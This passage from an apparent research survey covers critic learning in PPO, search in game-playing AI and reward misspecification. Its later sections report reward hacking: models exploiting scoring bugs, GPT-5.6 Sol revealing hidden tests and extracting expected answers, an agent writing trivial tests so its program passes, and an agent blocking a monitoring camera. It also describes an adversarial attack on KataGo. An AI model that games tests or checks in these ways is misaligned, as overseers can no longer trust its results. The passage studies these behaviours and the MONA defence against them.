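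In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used continuations to examine a critic's estimates. They trained Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with PPO. They chose 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 answers and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each point. At a success rate of 50%, even 256 continuations leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way, a pattern they call value flattening.

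Two other studies found much the same. Wang and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same people, measured how often a PPO critic got the direction of such changes right. Its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9% during training, so guessing would have been at least as good. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic's estimates for partial answers stayed close to the average reward of all answers to the same question. On problems the critic hadn't trained on, its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 when that average was used as the estimate for every partial answer. The true value of each partial answer was estimated from only 20 continuations, which could account for up to about 0.09 of either error.

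If a critic gives the same estimate throughout an answer, the λ = 1 row of the table above becomes the same as the row without a critic. This helps explain why developers lose so little when they switch to GRPO.

### Why the estimates are flat

Li and colleagues trace the flattening partly to the critic's training target. At λ = 1, the target at every token is the final reward R. If vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average of all T estimates in the answer, the critic's loss is:

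(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right measures how far the average estimate is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so any variation increases the loss. Suppose an answer turns out wrong, and the correct estimates were 0.6 in its first half and 0.1 in its second. These estimates have a loss of 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.185, while a critic that gave 0.35 throughout would have a loss of 0.1225.

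Across many continuations of the same partial answer, the estimate with the lowest average loss is the true success rate, so flat estimates aren't best overall. But a long partial answer rarely occurs twice in training, so the critic has to generalise from other answers, and a single outcome doesn't show where in the answer the chance of success changed.

The second cause is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them almost identically. Training on every token then produces many similar updates that pull neighbouring estimates together. Similar inputs helped TD-Gammon because the errors cancelled, but here they obscure important differences in value.

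Li and colleagues found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a maze in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The results of its moves are partly random, and the value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the researchers enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. This may be partly because larger mazes take more experience to learn.

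To fix this, they train the critic on only three tokens per answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% in very long answers. They leave the rest of PPO unchanged. The table shows the resulting average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model | General, 4B model | General, 8B model |
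|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 47.9 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
| PPO, few tokens | 45.6 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 |

The critic also became more accurate. Its error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main training positions. One would expect the most improvement at those positions, but in six example answers the error was also lower over the whole answer.

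It is less clear that the two proposed causes explain the gain. Training on three randomly placed tokens should also have weakened both causes, because it reduces the number of tokens just as much and the tokens are typically hundreds apart in a long answer. Yet with the 4B model it gave a score of 36.6 on mathematics, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Covering the end of the answer also seems to matter, since adding the token 95% of the way through raised the score from 44.1 to 45.6 and cut the rate of repetitive answers from 18% to 1%.

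### Can one forward pass contain the foresight?

Shan and colleagues propose a more fundamental reason why critics fail. An ordinary critic produces its estimate in one forward pass through a fixed number of network layers, and some calculations seem to need more sequential steps than that. One example is a long list of logic gates in which each gate takes the outputs of earlier gates as its inputs. If an answer is correct only when the last gate outputs 1, the answer's value depends on that gate's output, and nobody knows a general way to find that output without working through much of the list in order.

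Their argument uses two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. TC⁰ contains those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, if its size also grows at most polynomially. The argument has four steps:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass if its numerical precision is suitably limited.
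2. For some specially constructed decision problems, calculating the optimal value function is as hard as the hardest problems in P.
3. Most computer scientists believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no one-pass critic of practical size can represent all of these value functions, and adding parameters won't change that.
4. A transformer that writes out its reasoning performs another forward pass for every token. With enough tokens, it can solve any problem in P.

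If this applies to real tasks, a quick estimate can't capture all the foresight in V*, however long the critic trains. The critic would have to compute at least part of it when making the estimate.

Shan and colleagues kept an 8-billion-parameter model fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They compared the predictions with the results of 16 continuations from each of 14,190 partial answers, and repeated the training ten times for each size. Ordinary critics had almost the same error at every size, and their accuracy varied a lot between repetitions.

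They then trained generative critics, which write a short piece of reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These critics were more accurate at every size, improved with size, and varied less.

In a separate test that is closer to one-step choice, the researchers sampled several possible next passages for a partial answer and checked how often each critic scored the best one highest. With eight candidates, the ordinary critic did so 20% of the time and the generative critic 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Several candidates may have been nearly as good as the best, so these rates don't show how much an agent would lose by following either critic.

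OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a critic without further training, did much worse than the generative critic trained for the task. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40 percentage points, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. GPT-5's error fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the size and average success rate of the model under evaluation and asked GPT-5 to infer that model's abilities from the partial answer. Besides recognising correct steps, a critic has to predict whether the particular model it is evaluating will manage the remaining ones.

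Better value estimates improved training only slightly. The model trained with a generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. Three runs with an ordinary critic averaged 50.9%, and three with GRPO averaged 50.0%. The generative critic also needed about twice as much computation per iteration as PPO.

### How far the theory explains the results

The lack of improvement with size fits the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it for this task. The proofs concern exact values in constructed problems that can grow without limit. They don't show that mathematics answers of a few thousand tokens are among the hard cases, or that one forward pass can't give a good approximation. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory allows the reasoning to get longer as problems grow, whereas their critic could write at most 1,024 tokens.

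Some of the evidence suggests that critics perform poorly because of how they are trained. The ordinary critics varied so much between repetitions that the worse ones clearly fell short of what the same network could represent. Li and colleagues improved an ordinary critic without giving it extra computation. *T1* (2026), which describes a model trained to use a computer's command line, reports an even larger effect from doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the model's. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

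The best evidence that computation matters comes from Venkatraman and colleagues' experiment with Sudoku. The model filled in one cell per turn, and one version of the critic was given the solved grid while the model wasn't. This critic predicted rewards better than an ordinary one, and the model trained with it earned much more reward. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the puzzle already implies everything in the solved grid, and having the grid only saves the critic the computation needed to solve the puzzle. Better training might have closed some of the gap for an ordinary critic, but the result is consistent with solving the puzzle taking more than a single pass.

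### Other attempts at better estimates

Giving the critic extra information also helped in Venkatraman and colleagues' three other experiments. In one, the model had to predict the inputs or outputs of computer programs, and the critic could see other answers to the same problem and their rewards. This critic did better than the group average, which did slightly better than an ordinary critic. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports that a similar critic for mathematics led to higher accuracy than any other method it tested, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

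Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, mixes the critic's estimate with the group average. It starts with the group average alone and gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. TETHER beat an ordinary critic in all four tasks. It did better than the group average alone in two tasks, equally well in one and worse in Sudoku.

TPPO, Wang and colleagues' method, changes how the critic estimates the chance of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in continuations that succeed divided by its probability in those that fail. In the earlier example, a mistake 13.5 times as likely in failing continuations lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.11, and so the chance of success from 60% to 10%. The TPPO critic outputs a number for each token, adds these numbers, and converts the total into a probability. This design doesn't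 guarantee that the critic learns the correct ratios.

Compared with PPO, TPPO raised average mathematics scores from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers kept the model fixed and trained only the critics, TPPO's critic got the direction of value changes right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. During full training, the gap was larger, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four checkpoints. Such a small advantage seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement in mathematics scores.

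Chen and colleagues estimate values from other answers to the same question, without a critic. Numca, their simpler method, groups partial answers that contain the same numbers and averages their final rewards. Hista compares the language model's internal representations of partial answers and gives more weight to similar ones. On general mathematics problems, Hista's average error was 0.145, against 0.187 for a PPO critic and 0.208 for the group average. Sampling two continuations gave a slightly higher error than Hista, 0.160, and sampling three gave a lower one, 0.121. Adding Hista to critic-free training raised the average benchmark score by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points in 19 of 21 comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other two.

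## What look-ahead adds to a learned value

If a learned value already contained all possible foresight, searching through future moves before choosing one would add nothing. Board games are a good test of this because their rules give a perfect model of what each move leads to, and the same trained network can play with or without search.

### Playing strength with and without search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a value, which estimates who will win, and a policy, which gives a probability for each move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the finished program in a tournament. With five seconds of search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network alone, which played the move with the highest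 probability.

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, a lead of 2,130 points means losing about one game in 200,000, though no tournament could confirm that rate. The network alone was still a strong player. Its rating implies it would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

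Without search, the network chose its moves by policy, so this result doesn't measure one-step choice by value. A chess tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison. The tournament included AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type. The table shows their Elo ratings.

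| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A program with only a value network must choose by comparing the positions after each possible move, so it looks only one move ahead. This worked better than using the policy alone, but search added another 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. With those leads, the version with search should score about 93% or 94% against the version without it.

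### How search corrects an estimate

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has evaluated beyond that move. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. The bonus U is proportional to P/(1 + N), so it favours moves that the network considers likely and that have had few visits.
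2. When the program reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds it to the tree.
3. The program adds 1 to N for every move on the path and includes the new value in each Q.

At the end, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance of winning after move X and 60% after move Y. A one-step choice picks X. But the opponent has a strong reply to X, and the network estimates only a 10% chance after that reply. The first simulation of X returns 70%, and the second, which goes one move deeper, returns 10%. The average for X falls to 40%, below the 60% for Y, so the search turns to Y.

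Look-ahead exposes a bad move only if the network recognises the position after the opponent's reply as bad. Positions closer to the end of the game are usually easier to judge, and once the search reaches the end, the rules supply the result without an estimate.

For tasks with discounting, Singh and Yee's limit on the loss from one-step choice is 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any estimate. If an agent has a perfect model and compares all continuations n steps ahead before relying on its estimates, the limit becomes 2γⁿε/(1 − γ), because every extra step discounts the errors once more. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, looking 100 steps ahead reduces the limit from 198 to 73. Go has no discounting, so this guarantee doesn't apply there, and search helps only to the extent that it reaches positions where the network's estimates are more accurate.

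### Training the network on its own search

AlphaGo Zero also uses search to improve its network. After each game of self-play, the program has two better answers for every position: the actual winner z, which is +1 or −1, and the search probabilities π, which come from the visit counts. It adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the training loss pushes the value towards the result of the game. The second pushes the policy towards the moves that the search selected, and the third keeps the weights small. The network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next round of search starts from this better network and finds even better moves.

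The network's rating of 3,055 therefore comes largely from earlier look-ahead. Yet after 40 days and 29 million games, search still added over 2,000 points. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders, forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is easy to follow move by move, but a single stone on the far side of the board can change its outcome.

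### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to store as much look-ahead as possible in a network. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, the program picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

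The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a whole sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. Memorisation can't explain the model's puzzle score, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

This is the best evidence that one-step choice from stored values can replace search when choosing a move. But Stockfish had to search first to produce the values, and some of the foresight was lost in storing them. In the researchers' tournament, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. In tests with smaller networks of equal size, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with 2 layers to 81% with 16, but 32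 layers did not raise it further.

The program had three other weaknesses:

- It sees the board but not the earlier moves, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Its states lack the Markov property. The researchers made it treat any move that completes a repetition as a draw, but it still can't plan to avoid being forced into one.
- It sometimes fails to finish a won game. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so several moves can look equally good. Like the undiscounted agent that waits forever for a reward of 1, the program may never collect its win. The remedy was to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the program does use some search there.
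- A chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes. Other programs may punish these more than people do, which is one possible reason for its much lower rating of 2299 against programs on Lichess.

Later results are similar. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, trained on games played with tree search, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. The strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

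Deeper search doesn't always beat more accurate evaluation, however. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, from a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage at +7, when +3 means a winning chance above 99%. Its estimate stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Leela also used search, but its network seems to have recognised the fortress. Searching further did little to help Stockfish because the position looked just as favourable many moves later.

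### When search repeats the network's mistake

The Go program KataGo has a more serious problem of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo to beat it. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

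KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new opponents against the improved networks, and against a version they had themselves put through nine rounds of attack and defence (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table shows how often the opponents won. A visit is one simulation of the search, and KataGo is already superhuman at around 64 visits per move. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary.

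| KataGo network | Opponent's wins, less search | Opponent's wins, more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of defence | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

Search helped in every case but was not a reliable defence. Without search, the original network lost every game. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50. The opponent in the last row won only 4% of games, but a different opponent beat the same network in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at the same number of visits. Part of the drop in the opponents' win rates may occur because they predict KataGo's moves as if it didn't search, and these predictions get worse as it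 searches more.

Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on single positions where it had made its losing mistake. It found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games played at 1,600 visits when the search was raised to 500,000 visits. In five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with 1 billion visits per position.

One possible explanation is that tree search relies on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to. Suppose the network estimates a 99% chance of winning until the stones leave the board, and assigns the capturing moves such low probability that only one simulation in a hundred reaches the capture. The average is then still 98%, because most of the simulations repeat the same error.

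Opponents that trained against more search also set their traps further ahead. In games at 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search.

### Look-ahead in language-model agents

Go and chess programs are given the exact rules, but a language-model agent often has to predict the results of its actions with a learned model, whose errors build up with each step. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, all 20 steps of a 20-step prediction are right only 36% of the time.

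In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model's predictions more reliable. They used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and two games. In 2048, the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets.

In the first stage of training, a tree search tried moves in the real game, including ones that led to dead ends. The model read the results and chose a move. A model then condensed the results into a short explanation of why the chosen move was good and the others weren't, and the researchers trained the small model on thousands of these explanations.

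The second stage was reinforcement learning with a critic that estimates a position's value by playing many random games from it. These estimates reflect random play rather than the model's own policy, but they are fast to compute. In the game 2048, the random player can finish over 1,000 runs in less than 3 seconds, while the model takes 3 to 6 seconds to make a single move.

| Model | 2048, score | 2048 on a smaller grid, score | Sokoban, boxes placed | Sokoban with new controls, boxes placed |
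|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 721 | 187 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| After stage one | 3,335 | 429 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| After both stages | 4,504 | 464 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 4,040 | 1,184 | 1.89 | 1.83 |

The trained model beat GPT-5 at standard 2048, but improved much less on the smaller grid and with the new Sokoban controls, neither of which it had trained on. The 0.94 result also warrants some caution because the second training stage used the same Sokoban levels as the test.

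ProAct removes the tree search when choosing a move but keeps some look-ahead. Before each move, the trained model still writes out where several possible moves would lead and compares them. It uses its learned knowledge of how the game works to do this with less computation than tree search.

Other projects keep the simulation separate. *Seer* (2026) leaves a research agent's weights unchanged and adds a simulator that predicts what its tools will return. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) varies how far ahead the agent imagines, since longer predictions take more computation and are less reliable. Giving an agent a simulator may not be enough, though. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tend not to use one even when it would improve their foresight, and that larger or more capable models use it even less.

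### When foresight can be stored

An agent can store the results of look-ahead if it will face many similar situations and similar situations have similar outcomes. Most positions in chess games between people seem to meet these conditions closely enough for a large network to play very well. The goal and the environment also have to stay the same. If either changes, the agent must work out new values, as the rats did when their food became unpleasant, or replay old steps, as Dyna does.

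Recomputing is more useful when the outcome depends on a long, exact sequence or on one small detail. A ladder in Go is one example. A mathematical solution may be another, which would help explain why critics that reason before scoring did better. To recompute, the agent needs an accurate model, enough time, and accurate estimates at the points where the search stops.

Comparing the network's stored choice with the result of a search can reveal foresight that the network hasn't yet learned, and AlphaGo Zero's training uses this difference. But agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. KataGo's network and its search both overestimated KataGo's chances in some positions where its stones could be captured. The error was corrected only when the search reached the capture often enough to change its average estimate, or when the network was trained on new games that began from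 those positions. The new training protected KataGo against the original attack, but not against variants that opponents found later.

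## Accurate foresight about a misspecified reward

KataGo's overconfidence was a prediction error, and new games could correct at least part of it. More experience can't correct a misspecified reward, so the argument also needs premise 4, that the reward ranks outcomes correctly by the standards of whoever judges the agent's choices.

To see how a fault in the reward spreads, write the reward at each step as r + e, where r is the reward the designer should have given and e is the fault. For any policy, the value of a state then has two parts:

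V(s) = Vʳ(s) + E[e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …]

The value V under the misspecified reward is the sum of Vʳ, the value under the correct reward, and the expected discounted sum of later faults in the reward. Learning moves the estimate towards V, so the estimate comes to include both parts. Once it is exact, the TD errors average zero, and the learning signal gives no evidence that the reward is wrong. Small faults also add up. With γ = 0.99, a fault of 0.01 at every step changes every value by 1.

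Some faults in a reward do not matter, however. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. Doubling every reward does not change that order, and bonuses covered by the shaping theorem do not change the best policy.

### When foresight makes the outcome worse

Suppose the agent in the three-state example controls a pump that fills a tank. The exit at A, with a reward of 2, stops the pump at a safe level. Going on through B and C gives a reward of 10 because a sensor reports a full tank. In fact, the tank has overflowed, and the designer would have given this outcome −50. With γ = 0.9, three agents starting at A get these expected returns:

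| Agent | Choice at A | Return the agent receives | Return by the designer's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next reward | Exit | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores rewards and flips a coin | Either | 5.05 | −19.25 |
| Makes one-step choices with exact values | Go on | 8.1 | −40.5 |

The agent with exact values gets the highest return available, consistent with premise 1, but it also causes the most harm. The coin-flipper, which ignores rewards, causes less than half as much.

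Learning can also cause the harm suddenly. Suppose the agent learns its values, with a step size of ½, from recorded runs that always go on. After one pass through the three states, its estimate for B is still 0, so it would choose the exit, and its choices would give no sign of the problem. After two passes the estimate is 2.25, so the agent values going on at 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, slightly more than the 2 it gets from the exit. It now goes on, and the return by the designer's standards drops from 2 to −40.5.

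Foresight can also reduce the harm from a bad reward. If the fault were in the exit instead, so that the reward of 2 came with the flood and the reward of 10 was deserved, the short-sighted agent would cause the flood and the farsighted one would avoid it. Foresight makes an agent better at earning reward in the long run, so the harm depends on where the faults in the reward are.

### Larger networks and lower true reward

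In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this problem in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, which they call proxies, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network.

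As the researchers made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting, so the average speed rose, but the waiting cars never finished their journeys.

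Comparing the two rewards may not reveal such a problem in advance. They usually had a strong positive correlation, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tested several detectors that compared an agent's behaviour with a trusted agent's. Each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The diabetes simulation shows why premise 4 must specify whose standards count. The proxy reward measured the patient's medical risk, while the true reward measured the cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits would have. A doctor might well prefer this treatment even though it counts as a failure under the true reward.

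A faulty reward doesn't always make a capable agent do badly on the true reward. Under the other four proxies, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, although longer training still did under one of them. In Riverraid, an agent rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points, because it passed more checkpoints.

These agents were small by current standards. Pan and colleagues also enlarged the policy and critic networks together, so their results don't show how much of the harm came from better value estimates and how much from policies that acted on those estimates better.

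### Cheating by current language models

Language models now do similar things when they write and run software. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. It found that the models knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. So they could predict what people wanted but didn't always act on it.

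METR (2026) later found so much cheating that it could no longer measure a model's abilities reliably. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how these attempts are scored:

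| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and excluding runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. But the same behaviour looks more than 20 times as capable if the score alone defines success.

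METR doesn't attribute the cheating to learned values, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Other results suggest that reward hacking doesn't require a learned critic. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tasks with tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive because it covers only one pair of models. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which has no critic, so if it caused the difference, a learned value estimate can't have been responsible.

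It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more:

- *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed violations on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, in samples of 49. They fell again with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions didn't give every model the same access to the internet or to the code's version history, which may explain part of the difference.
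- *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far an agent's score on visible tests exaggerates the quality of its program. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but relatively high rates for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. Models may also still cheat as often as before, but on harder tasks.

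These studies measure different kinds of behaviour, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining them into a single rate. They also differ from Pan and colleagues' experiment, which kept the reward fixed and changed the agent, because developers can change both a model's rewards and the rest of its training between versions. The recent evidence therefore supports the claim that capable models sometimes exploit faulty rewards, but not the claim that greater capability always makes this worse.

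### Foresight from an overseer

If accurate foresight about a bad reward is harmful, a designer could try to get the foresight from somewhere else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose such a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Some researchers want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so for a language model a single step can be an entire answer of thousands of tokens.

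An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises the reward plus the expected value of what follows:

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

MONA replaces the second term:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a formula. The agent gets this approval straight away, and the training ignores any reward or approval the agent receives in later steps.

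Both sums are immediate signals that contain foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the foresight comes from rewards that followed similar actions in the past, so it favours any strategy that has led to high reward, even if nobody understands why. Under MONA, it comes from what the overseer expects.

In the pump example, suppose the overseer doesn't know about the faulty sensor and sees no benefit in going on. The overseer gives going on an approval score of 0, so the agent compares 2 with 0 and takes the exit. This prevents a flood, even though the overseer didn't know there was any danger. But if the overseer wrongly gives going on a score of 5, the agent floods the floor. And if the reward of 10 were deserved for a reason the overseer couldn't foresee, the agent would lose 6.1 by exiting.

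MONA can still use a critic, and Farquhar and colleagues trained one in their language-model experiments. But MONA divides each run into separate one-step runs before training, so a critic can't carry a later step's reward back to an earlier step.

### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues use a definition from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, in which an agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it would let the agent achieve a higher score. These incentives can be found using a diagram with arrows from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly influences. The agent can have a control incentive over X only if a path of arrows leads from its action through X to a reward that counts towards its objective.

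In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later states. Every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all these states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. According to the theorem, the agent therefore has control incentives over the immediate result of its action, the reward and the approval, but over no later state or reward, so it gains nothing by setting up a reward hack for later.

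The agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the present action, for example by making a bad plan look promising. The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If it does, the diagram has a path from the action through later states to the approval, and the incentive returns.

### Does it work in practice?

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, which scored higher the more of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long programs. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

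The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. The only difference was that, in ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced how the model had written the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, each on the same already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests. Both kinds of agent had tried the cheating strategy during training.

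The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. This gives a measured reward of about 2, while a reward that subtracts 1 for the second box would give about 0.

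The researchers calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. An agent that optimised one step at a time with this approval behaved correctly. The more steps an agent optimised over, the more likely it was to block the camera.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for good performance and too short for reward hacking. With no approval, a one-step agent was worse at the task, but it hacked less than one with very noisy approval.

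An agent that had already learned to block the camera every time also unlearned this behaviour when trained with MONA. This shows that MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

The grid experiment is good evidence that the incentives work as the theorem predicts, but it assumes an overseer whose forecasts come from the correct reward. The programming experiment is more realistic in this respect, because its scores for the tests were designed to leave out something important.

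A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to make two bidding agents collude across a series of auctions. The agents tried several ways of colluding but eventually bid up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup.

### Approval based on outcomes

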